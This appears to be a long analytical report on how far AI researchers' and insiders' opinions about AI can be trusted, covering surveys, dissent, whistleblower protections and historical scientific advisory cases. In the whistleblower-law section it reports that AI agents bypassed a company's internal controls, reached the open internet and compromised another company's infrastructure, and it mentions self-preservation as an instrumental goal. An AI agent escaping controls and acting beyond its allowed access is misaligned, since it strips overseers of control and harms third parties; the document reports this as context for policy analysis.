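| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

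The positive and ambivalent groups, who see large benefits, make up 61.5% of the scientists and 25.6% of the public. If the sceptics see large risks, then 50.4% of the scientists and 46.5% of the public do.

The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in the United States. Of 1,013 AI experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Earlier surveys on nanotechnology and synthetic biology also found that the public saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did.

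Self-selection or experience could produce this gap over benefits. Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025 for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. Most of the practitioners used chatbots and coding models at work, while fewer than 30% of the public respondents used any AI at work. People who use a tool every day may have learned what it is good for, or they may have jobs that it suits.

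### Researchers in companies and universities

If pay strongly shaped opinion, industry researchers should be more favourable to AI than university researchers, especially on questions that affect profits, such as whether companies may train their models on other people's writing and pictures. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 43% of industry researchers and 47% of university researchers would allow this only with the creator's explicit permission, a difference that was not significant. The figure for the UK public was 37%, but a quarter of the public answered "don't know". Among respondents who gave an opinion, the figures were about 49% for the public, 49% for university researchers and 45% for industry researchers.

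Loakman and Lin found a much wider gap on a similar question, with 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public in favour of letting companies train on public data without the copyright holders' consent. They raise a possible conflict of interest, since many AI jobs pay well and easier access to data could speed up a practitioner's research and career. This is plausible, but they combined academics with people from industry, so their figures cannot show whether answers differed by type of employer. They also recruited through university mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. Tech Brew (2025) reports a gap of five points in the larger survey, where 25% of industry researchers and 20% of the UK public would let companies train on anything publicly available. That survey also offered respondents a compromise, in which creators could opt out.

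On other questions, O'Donovan and colleagues found small differences in both directions. Researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. Almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% of researchers in universities and research organisations. Similar shares in each sector thought computer scientists were best placed to understand AI's risks. The published comparisons by sector do not include the overall balance of benefits and risks, which would have been the most useful comparison here.

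An employer's influence therefore looks modest in these data, though the comparison would miss any stake that academics and company researchers share.

### Knowing the case for danger

In AI, people who warn about the technology can also claim to know the arguments best. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience of machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers.

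Many of the experts knew little about the safety literature. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that effective communication about safety should start by explaining them.

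Causation may run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers choose their field much as philosophers of religion do, and their careers also depend on the view that the danger is serious enough to need their work. Only about ten of them took part, most from the fellowship programme Field belonged to. The comparison between industry and academia is also fragile, because one group had about 18 people and the difference was 0.3 points.

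Although some respondents were unfamiliar with the terms, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At the same time, 43% thought people generally overstated these risks.

### Faster, slower or not at all

Opinions on a technology's benefits and harms do not settle whether it should continue, since someone can expect great benefits and still want a pause. In 2023, the organisation AI Impacts asked researchers about the pace of AI progress. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, about 35% wanted slower progress, a similar share wanted it faster and 27% were content with the current speed. Those who wanted "much faster" progress, at 15.6%, outnumbered those who wanted "much slower" by three to one.

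Three years later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable models. The American public held a similar view that autumn. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

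So researchers may now be much closer to the public on the pace of AI development than on its benefits. If the same population really moved from about 35% to more than half while the industry was growing, it moved against its apparent financial interest, which would give the change some weight. But the two surveys asked different questions of different samples. "Slowing or stopping" also combines a slowdown, which most careers would survive, with a halt, which would end many of them. And leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown by then, as Ortutay and Sanders note, so an employee who agreed was not necessarily defying anyone.

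Members of the public can also have a stake in the technology, so their views are not a neutral standard. Ortutay and Sanders quote a lorry driver who fears that self-driving lorries will take his job. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten Americans want the government to make protecting workers a priority.

People with relevant skill and less of a career at stake would make a better comparison. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting many kinds of events, are one such group, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes them. In spring 2026 the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among the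 public. By the superforecasters' standard, the AI experts were not exaggerating their field's progress on this question, and the public was the outlier. These forecasts can eventually be checked against events, unlike opinions about whether AI is worthwhile.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the engineers who designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, and noticed that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with closeness to it. He distinguished three positions:

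- The people who produce the knowledge see the awkward test results and the assumptions behind the figures, so they have doubts.
- People one step away, such as managers and officials who are committed to the technology but did not build it, hear the conclusions without most of the doubts and are the most certain.
- People further away, who are hostile to the programme or committed to a rival, are uncertain again.

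MacKenzie argued that people at a middle distance from a technology are less uncertain about it than those closer to it or further away. He called this the certainty trough, after the dip it forms on a graph of uncertainty against distance. If he is right, a public inquiry should be warier of a company's executives and investors than of its engineers.

O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support a version of this claim, that AI looks more enchanting from a distance. Their survey is a weak test because it covers the people who do the research and the comparison surveys cover the public, with no group in between. When asked about training data, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. The public's greater uncertainty fits the outer edge of the trough, but ordinary unfamiliarity with the subject would also explain it.

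Other results fit MacKenzie's account only loosely. Company researchers, who may work closest to the products, worried more about hype. The superforecasters, who are one step removed, expected faster progress than the experts did, but people can predict an early date without being confident in it. Bao and colleagues found more ambivalence among scientists than among the public, but an ambivalent person can be quite sure that both the risks and the benefits are large. Outside AI, 93% of urologists preferred surgery in 1998, which seems to contradict MacKenzie unless surgeons count as users of an operation rather than producers of the knowledge about it.

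For AI, MacKenzie's claim remains a reasonable suspicion. A proper test would ask engineers, executives, investors and business customers the same question about one system, and ask each how sure they are.

### Who answers, and what the question suggests

Most of the researchers invited to these surveys did not reply. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Their 4,260 usable responses amount to 4.3% of the people they invited. The response rate was about 8% for Bao and colleagues, 10% for Field and 15% for AI Impacts.

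A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The true share among researchers could match the public's 28% only if researchers with that opinion were about a quarter as likely as the rest to give a usable response. A bias that large seems unlikely, so the gap with the public is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because nobody knows what the 96% who gave no usable response think.

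In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions adopted the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. AI Impacts may also have a stake in the results. Some critics pointed out that it had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on this danger.

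In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, survey leader Katja Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have left in protest. Her best evidence is that the median answer was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who had no evident cause to promote.

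That largely answers the charge that too many of the survey's respondents were worried researchers, but the wording may still have affected the numbers. AI Impacts mentions an experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before estimating the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, which is fair, but the result still makes the exact figure of 5% hard to rely on.

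O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for asking researchers to forecast catastrophe. In their own survey, which used an open question, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. But a newspaper could report either that researchers fear extinction or that they do not, depending on which survey it cited.

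Even careful pollsters can misreport what they asked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the surveys, asked respondents what percentage of the panel would eventually judge AI progress to have been rapid, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that a predicted share of the panel is not a probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then corrected its wording.

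Few of the surveys asked about stopping. Field offered the answer "We should never build AGI" and defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Most of the safety researchers instead answered that we should build it "eventually, but not soon". A question with only "faster" and "slower" as answers would not have separated these two views.

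### A study that could separate the explanations

None of these surveys recorded what respondents thought before they entered the field. De Cruz asked her respondents to remember, but people may revise their memories to suit their present views. Researchers could instead run a panel study, recruiting students as they begin postgraduate work in computing, statistics and neighbouring subjects. They would question the students every six months for ten years, including those who left the field or never joined it. The students would say how beneficial and how dangerous they thought AI was, and whether its development should speed up, carry on, slow down, pause or stop. They would also take a factual test written jointly by supporters and critics of AI, and report their employer, pay and shares.

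Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Stage | Self-selection | Knowledge | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before specialising | Future insiders already favour AI more | No gap | No gap |
| During training | Little change | Views shift as test scores rise, whatever job follows | Little change |
| After taking a job | Little change | Views shift only if the job teaches something new | Views grow more favourable, most of all where pay and shares are largest |
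| After leaving | Little change | The new views last | Views drift back |

All three causes may operate together, and the study could estimate the size of each, but it would need to be large. If one student in five joined an AI company and about half of all students favoured a slowdown, the study would need about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in support for a slowdown between those who joined and those who did not.

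Growing enthusiasm can lead people to apply for a job, so the study would also need some random assignment. If an internship had more qualified applicants than places, the company could choose among them by lottery, so that the winners and losers would differ only by chance. To measure the effect of knowledge, the researchers could offer a random half of the students a course on the best arguments for and against AI.

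The same design could be used to study people who warn about AI. Students who joined safety organisations would also come to have salaries, colleagues and reputations that depended on a particular answer, and the motive explanation predicts that their views would move in the opposite direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could start sooner because it already surveys the same experts repeatedly. It could add a question about stopping AI development and note when members change employers. This would record moves between universities, companies and safety organisations, but it would not show what those experts believed before they chose to work in AI.

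## What dissent costs insiders, and who stays silent

Insiders can give their views confidentially in surveys, but the public mostly hears from people willing to write articles, give interviews or testify at inquiries. If speaking against a technology harms insiders more than speaking for it, doubters will speak less often. The public will then get a skewed picture of opinion in the field, even if everyone who speaks is sincere.

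Suppose a field has 100 insiders, 40 of whom doubt that it should continue. If 5% of the doubters and 50% of the 60 supporters speak in public, outsiders hear from 2 doubters and 30 supporters. Doubt then looks like a fringe opinion held by about 6% of the field, rather than 40%.

An outsider who knew what share of each side speaks could correct for this, just as joining rates would allow a correction for self-selection. Dividing the 2 doubters who speak by 0.05 and the 30 supporters who speak by 0.5 gives the full 40 and 60. Without those rates, the outsider cannot tell this field from one in which 6% have doubts and both sides are equally likely to speak. Complete silence is hard to interpret too. If each of the 40 doubters independently has a 5% chance of speaking, there is a 13% chance that none of them does. If each has a 1% chance, the chance of complete silence is 67%.

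Resignations can hide doubt further. If the two doubters who are willing to speak out resign first, someone who counts only current insiders will hear 30 supporters and no doubters.

The doubters who speak may also differ from those who don't. Retired people and people with savings can best withstand a penalty, and people with strong convictions are the most willing to accept one. An engineer who only wants her field to slow down has less reason to risk her job, so outsiders may wrongly conclude that all critics want to shut the field down.

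### Keeping quiet and pretending to agree

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 for a related problem. By his definitions, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, a person's private preference is what they would express without social pressure, and their public preference is what they convey to others. People falsify their preferences when they choose a public preference that differs from their private one.

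Pretending to support the field goes further than silence, because the person misstates a view. Suppose that 10 of the 38 silent doubters tell a reporter that they support the field. Outsiders now hear from 2 doubters and 40 supporters, so doubt appears to be about 5%. Silence still causes nearly all of the understatement of doubt in this example.

Pretence may matter more inside the field. A doubter who hears only support from her colleagues will think she is alone, which gives her another reason to keep quiet. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Once a few people had spoken safely, many others followed. A sudden wave of warnings from a profession could likewise express old doubts that had become safer to voice, rather than new evidence of danger.

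### What happens to people who expose fraud

The size of the penalty is easiest to study in corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting fraud, and that detection did not rely on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Employees brought about 18% of the cases to light.

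In 82% of the cases with an identified employee whistleblower, the whistleblower alleged that their employer had retaliated by firing them, pushing them out or significantly changing their responsibilities, according to an earlier version of the paper quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2007).

The 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, a broader survey of US workers, suggests a much lower rate. According to a summary by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 65% of workers who had seen wrongdoing reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. Among those who kept quiet, 46% cited fear of retaliation. So out of every 100 workers who saw wrongdoing, about 14 reported it and said they experienced retaliation, while about 16 kept quiet at least partly out of fear of it.

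Retaliation often comes quickly. National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face* describes another survey, in which 72% of employees who had experienced retaliation said it happened within three weeks of their first report. The short interval makes it more plausible that the report led to the retaliation, though these are the employees' own accounts.

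The 82% figure probably overstates how often speaking up harms an employee. It comes from frauds serious enough to become public, and such a company may dismiss many people who had nothing to do with exposing the fraud. An employee whose manager listens and fixes the problem never appears in such a study.

Both figures could also understate the cost, because the people who expect the harshest treatment are the most likely to stay silent. Suppose that 20 of the 40 doubters would lose their jobs for speaking and 20 would not. If one of the first group and nine of the second speak, researchers who study only the speakers will find that 10% lost their jobs, although half of all the doubters would have lost theirs by speaking. Researchers also struggle to count confidential settlements and jobs that employers quietly decline to offer known critics.

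A stronger study would use employment records to compare whistleblowers with colleagues who knew the same facts and said nothing. But it would still measure what people lose by exposing a crime, which the law encourages. Someone who says a lawful technology should stop has less protection and may threaten every colleague's job.

### Gofman and Tamplin at Livermore

John Gofman, a physician and biophysicist, worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where he helped establish a division of biology and medicine in 1962. The laboratory depended on the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to both promote nuclear power and ensure its safety. An official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, calls this a "statutory conflict of interest".

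In 1969 Gofman and his colleague Arthur Tamplin concluded that low doses of radiation were 20 times as risky as the government had stated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *John Gofman, 88; physicist warned about radiation risks*. They calculated that 32,000 more Americans would die of cancer each year if everybody received the maximum dose that the AEC permitted from reactors. This worst case did not reflect the doses that people living near reactors actually received. Gofman went beyond estimating the risk and called for a five-year moratorium on new nuclear plants.

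The best-documented penalty is the loss of research funding. The Los Angeles Times reports that Gofman and Tamplin lost virtually all of theirs. The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, a sympathetic account, dates the first cuts to 1972, when the AEC removed the funding for 12 of Tamplin's 13 staff. It adds that the commission later threatened to withdraw $250,000 for Gofman's cancer research. Gofman asked the National Cancer Institute for replacement funds, did not get them, and resigned.

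The reasons for these decisions are harder to establish. The Nation attributes the institute's refusal to a blacklist that extended across the federal government, but funders often reject applications for ordinary reasons. Gofman's oral history, published by ORAU, a consortium of universities, includes sections on being ostracised and on AEC sanctions, but it is first-hand testimony from one side of the dispute. A note in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* mentions his belief that no dose was safe and connects his difficulties to his "public views and outspoken style". That wording leaves open whether the officials objected to his science, his campaigning or both.

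The government also responded to the substance of the warning. In *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, Calabrese traces the creation of BEIR I, an expert committee on radiation risk, to Gofman's Senate testimony in early 1970, and concludes that the dispute significantly changed how the United States and other countries assessed cancer risk. Gofman and Tamplin influenced the field even though they lost their place in it, but a younger scientist at Livermore could easily have paid more attention to what happened to their funding than to that influence.

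### Three engineers who resigned first

On 2 February 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose. Time described them as middle managers who had spent most of their working lives building and promoting nuclear plants. They called in the press to announce that they would work full time for a ballot measure to restrict new reactors in California.

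Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter that reactors, the fuel cycle and waste storage were unsafe, and that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage. He also feared an economy based on plutonium and objected to nuclear weapons. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan, Good Morning America's *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) connected Bridenbaugh's resignation to General Electric's Mark 1 reactor design. Five reactors at the damaged plant were of that type. The accident does not by itself show that Bridenbaugh was right about the design, because a tsunami had knocked out the plant's cooling.

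General Electric continued to defend its reactors. No retaliation against the engineers is documented, because they left before they had said anything in public that the company could punish. They gave up well-paid jobs, so their warning went against their financial interest. But they became campaigners the same day, so they too had a stake in being right.

Voters rejected the ballot measure, but *In Memoriam*, a tribute to Bridenbaugh from Committee to Bridge the Gap, a group he had worked with, credits the campaign with a state law that is still in force. The law bars new nuclear plants in California until there is a solution for high-level radioactive waste.

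### Exit agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign in 2024 and put nearly $2 million at risk.

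Employers often offer departing staff extra money in return for such a promise. OpenAI's terms were harsher because they threatened pay for work already done. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not know to allow for it when former employees said nothing critical.

OpenAI withdrew the terms after the press reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat is well documented, but there is no documented case of the company carrying it out. That distinction matters for judging OpenAI's conduct, but it matters less for judging how much outsiders heard, because an unused threat can still keep people quiet.

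In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

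- not to prohibit criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay
- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

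The signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. They evidently thought the company might punish them, though their anonymity does not prove that it would have.

In a more recent case, Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish which account is true. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger legal protection, argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation discourages remaining employees from speaking up.

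### What a stock-market listing changes

The sums at stake have grown since 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed publicly for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83 and that they closed at $97.17 on the first day. Employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, as well as more than 1.1 billion in other forms of equity.

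In *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, Fore (2026) puts the total value of employees' holdings at $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. A few very large holdings pull that average up. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, so the typical holding may be closer to $10 million.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. It filed confidentially for a US IPO on 8 June 2026 without giving a timetable (CNA, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*, 2026). In August its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

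A stock market listing has two opposite effects on what insiders say. Fore reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. An employee with $10 million in stock could therefore get about $1 million in cash on the first day, before tax. That money makes it easier to resign and speak out, because the employee no longer depends on a monthly salary.

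The same person would still have $9 million in shares. If halting development of more powerful models halved the share price, that person would lose $4.5 million, more than twice what Kokotajlo risked. One employee's criticism is unlikely to move the price, so an employee who speaks out would probably lose little on these shares. But the whole workforce has a financial reason to hope that continuing is right, so the shares are more likely to encourage motivated reasoning than silence.

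Fore also reports that Anthropic's seven founders, each with about $19.9 billion, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge reduces what they personally stand to gain, but they may still care a great deal about how much their chosen causes receive.

### Laws about breaking the law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, so an insider who reports a lawful danger may be unprotected. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no single federal law targets companies that develop highly capable AI. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless there has been a data breach, harm to consumers or an effect on investors.

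In July 2026, OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee, who could not have pointed to any offence.

The main laws and proposals differ in whom they cover and how serious a danger must be:

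| Measure | Status | Warnings it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | In force | "Substantial and specific" dangers, but only when government employees report them |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025 | "Substantial and specific" dangers that AI company employees report |
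| Amendment to the US defence bill | Proposed in June 2026 | Nearly the same as the AI bill, with contractors included |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |

A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. In mid-October 2026, the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, was still urging Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

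California's law may protect fewer people than its supporters suggest. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. New York's law goes further than most states' because it protects more than reports of illegal acts. The state's attorney general has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wish (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

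Anthropic's listing may give its employees some additional protection. Public companies must tell investors about important cybersecurity incidents, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects their employees when they report fraud against shareholders. An employee might therefore have a case if they believed that Anthropic had misled investors about a danger, but would not have one if they believed that the company had described the danger accurately and should stop anyway.

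Even the broadest proposals would help little with that second kind of dissent. A report that a particular model could help someone make a biological weapon might describe a "substantial and specific" danger, but the opinion that nobody should build more powerful models is a judgement about how much risk the benefits justify and who may impose that risk. Minor's letter, which objected to reactors, waste storage and nuclear weapons in general, would also be hard to fit into these laws.

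There is a reasonable case for leaving such opinions out. A company can hardly be expected to keep paying an engineer to campaign for its closure, and courts would be poor judges of whether a whole technology is worthwhile. But these reasons support, at most, a right to dismiss the engineer, not a right to take back pay already earned or to demand silence for life.

### When dissent pays

Some dissenters gain by speaking. Gofman lost his funding but became known as the father of the antinuclear movement. The three General Electric engineers later founded a consulting firm together, and Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that makes forecasts about AI. The people who resigned from AI companies with public warnings in 2026 also received a lot of attention. However, outsiders remember dissenters like these and are much more likely to overlook people who spoke up and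 then struggled to find work.

Some US regulators pay awards to whistleblowers, and critics say these encourage claims without merit. Dyck and colleagues found that money and reputation helped explain who exposed corporate fraud. The awards are for evidence of lawbreaking, so someone who only thinks a lawful technology should stop cannot collect one. However, an advocacy group may offer that person a job or a grant.

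Employers also differ in how much criticism they tolerate. Neel Nanda signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind. One example cannot show how the company would treat a less prominent employee, or one who called for it to stop its main work.

If the rewards for dissent became large enough, the distortion would reverse. Suppose that 30% of the 40 doubters spoke in public and only 10% of the 60 supporters did, perhaps because supporters feared public hostility. Outsiders would hear 12 doubters and 6 supporters, so 67% of the people they heard would be doubters, even though the actual share was still 40%. Outsiders cannot tell from the number of public warnings which of these situations a field is in.

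A list experiment could measure employees' private opinions without asking anyone to reveal theirs. Researchers would give a random half of a company's employees four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus "This company should stop training more powerful models". Each employee would report only how many statements they agreed with. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of the employees would agree with the extra statement, and nobody could tell which ones.

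The method requires many participants, because answers to the harmless statements vary too. If the number of statements each person agrees with has a standard deviation of about one, a margin of error of ten percentage points requires roughly 800 people in each group. At Anthropic, that would mean replies from about 30% of the staff.

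## Four fields that judged their own work

Employees seldom get a formal chance to say whether their field should go on, but scientists in four fields have had one, either because a government asked them or because they raised the question themselves. Physicists advised on the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Biologists paused some of their own genetic experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers paused some of theirs in 2012. In 2024 another group of biologists argued that nobody should make a kind of organism that some of them had hoped to create. Readers can compare what these insiders advised with what they stood to lose and, in the older cases, with what happened later.

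### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American physicists wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to fuse heavy forms of hydrogen, and might release a thousand times as much energy as existing weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to pursue it. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the commission wanted to know how much money, talent and facilities the Super would require, whether the United States would use it, and how many existing bombs it would be worth.

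Eight of the nine members met at the end of October. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the meeting. The others included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, Harvard president James Conant, and the director of Bell Laboratories. They heard from a diplomat, intelligence and military officers, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber. Nobody invited Luis Alvarez, a Berkeley physicist who was campaigning for the bomb with his colleague Ernest Lawrence. He stood at the entrance to the building and watched the participants come and go.

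The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years, but no member wanted to give it high priority. Six members said the United States should never build it, because it "might become a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but suggested inviting other nations to join the United States in a pledge not to build it.

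The members had little to lose by this advice. None of their jobs depended on the Super, and hardly anyone else's did. Edward Teller, its most persistent advocate, later recalled that only three senior physicists had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, one for eight months, another for about two months and the third for one month. The committee was rejecting one project in a field that it wanted to expand, and it also urged the commission to study ways of producing more material for atomic bombs and to step up work on tactical ones.

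The advocates had somewhat more to gain. Lawrence and Alvarez planned to build a reactor that would supply the Super with tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and Teller's lobbying eventually led to a second weapons laboratory. But Lawrence had given the hydrogen bomb little attention before the Soviet test, so fear that the Soviets would build one explains his campaign at least as well as ambition does.

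The committee's near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because its eight members persuaded one another over a weekend and their opinions were not independent. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and nine days later he signed the statement that nobody should ever produce it. On the Saturday of the meeting Fermi and Rabi both leaned towards going ahead, but by the Sunday they opposed it. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, thought the committee might well have favoured the bomb without Conant's "unswerving opposition".

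Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and a member of the committee, opposed the Super but later estimated that it would be two to three times cheaper than atomic bombs per square mile destroyed. His estimate deserves more trust because it did not support his position. The committee had said only that the comparison was uncertain.

The commissioners split three to two against the bomb. In a report printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they acknowledged that the problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". President Truman referred it to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence, who recommended going ahead. Truman agreed at a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950.

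Later events supported some of the committee's judgements and contradicted others. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, well within five years. The majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would produce one within a decade, but the Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Oppenheimer had also told Alvarez that the Soviets would not build the weapon if the Americans held back. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that his government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued its own work.

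The committee's military argument has held up better. It said that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation even if the Soviets had the Super. The physicist Herbert York reached a similar conclusion in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and judged the committee's advice basically correct. York had been the first director of the laboratory that Teller lobbied for, so his former career gave him no reason to side with the committee. By 1975, however, he was a prominent supporter of arms control, and nobody can test what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice.

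### "Technically sweet"

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and opposition among the scientists faded. Oppenheimer explained why at his 1954 security clearance hearing. "When you see something that is technically sweet," he said, "you go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it afterwards. He said he could not imagine the committee writing in the same tone in 1949 if it had known what it knew by 1951.

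This is an odd thing to say about a weapon he had rejected as potentially genocidal, because a better design made it no less so. If his account is accurate, an elegant solution weakened a judgement that was supposed to rest on ethics, even though no money or promotion was involved. People who enjoy working on a problem may stop asking whether anyone should solve it. Ulam described a related attitude when he wrote that he had never thought it immoral "to try to calculate physical phenomena".

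The change has other explanations. A workable design made a Soviet bomb more likely too, which gave anyone who shared Fermi and Rabi's view a good reason to reconsider. The Korean War had also begun. Bethe had refused to work on the Super but agreed to help after the war broke out, though he still hoped the bomb would prove impossible.

Oppenheimer also had a reason to play down his moral objections, since his accusers said he had obstructed the bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed the cross-examination in which he conceded that the majority's statement had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. The government withdrew his security clearance. The council of the American Physical Society warned that an adviser who feared such treatment might give "advice that is politically safe rather than technically valid", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

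### Recombinant DNA

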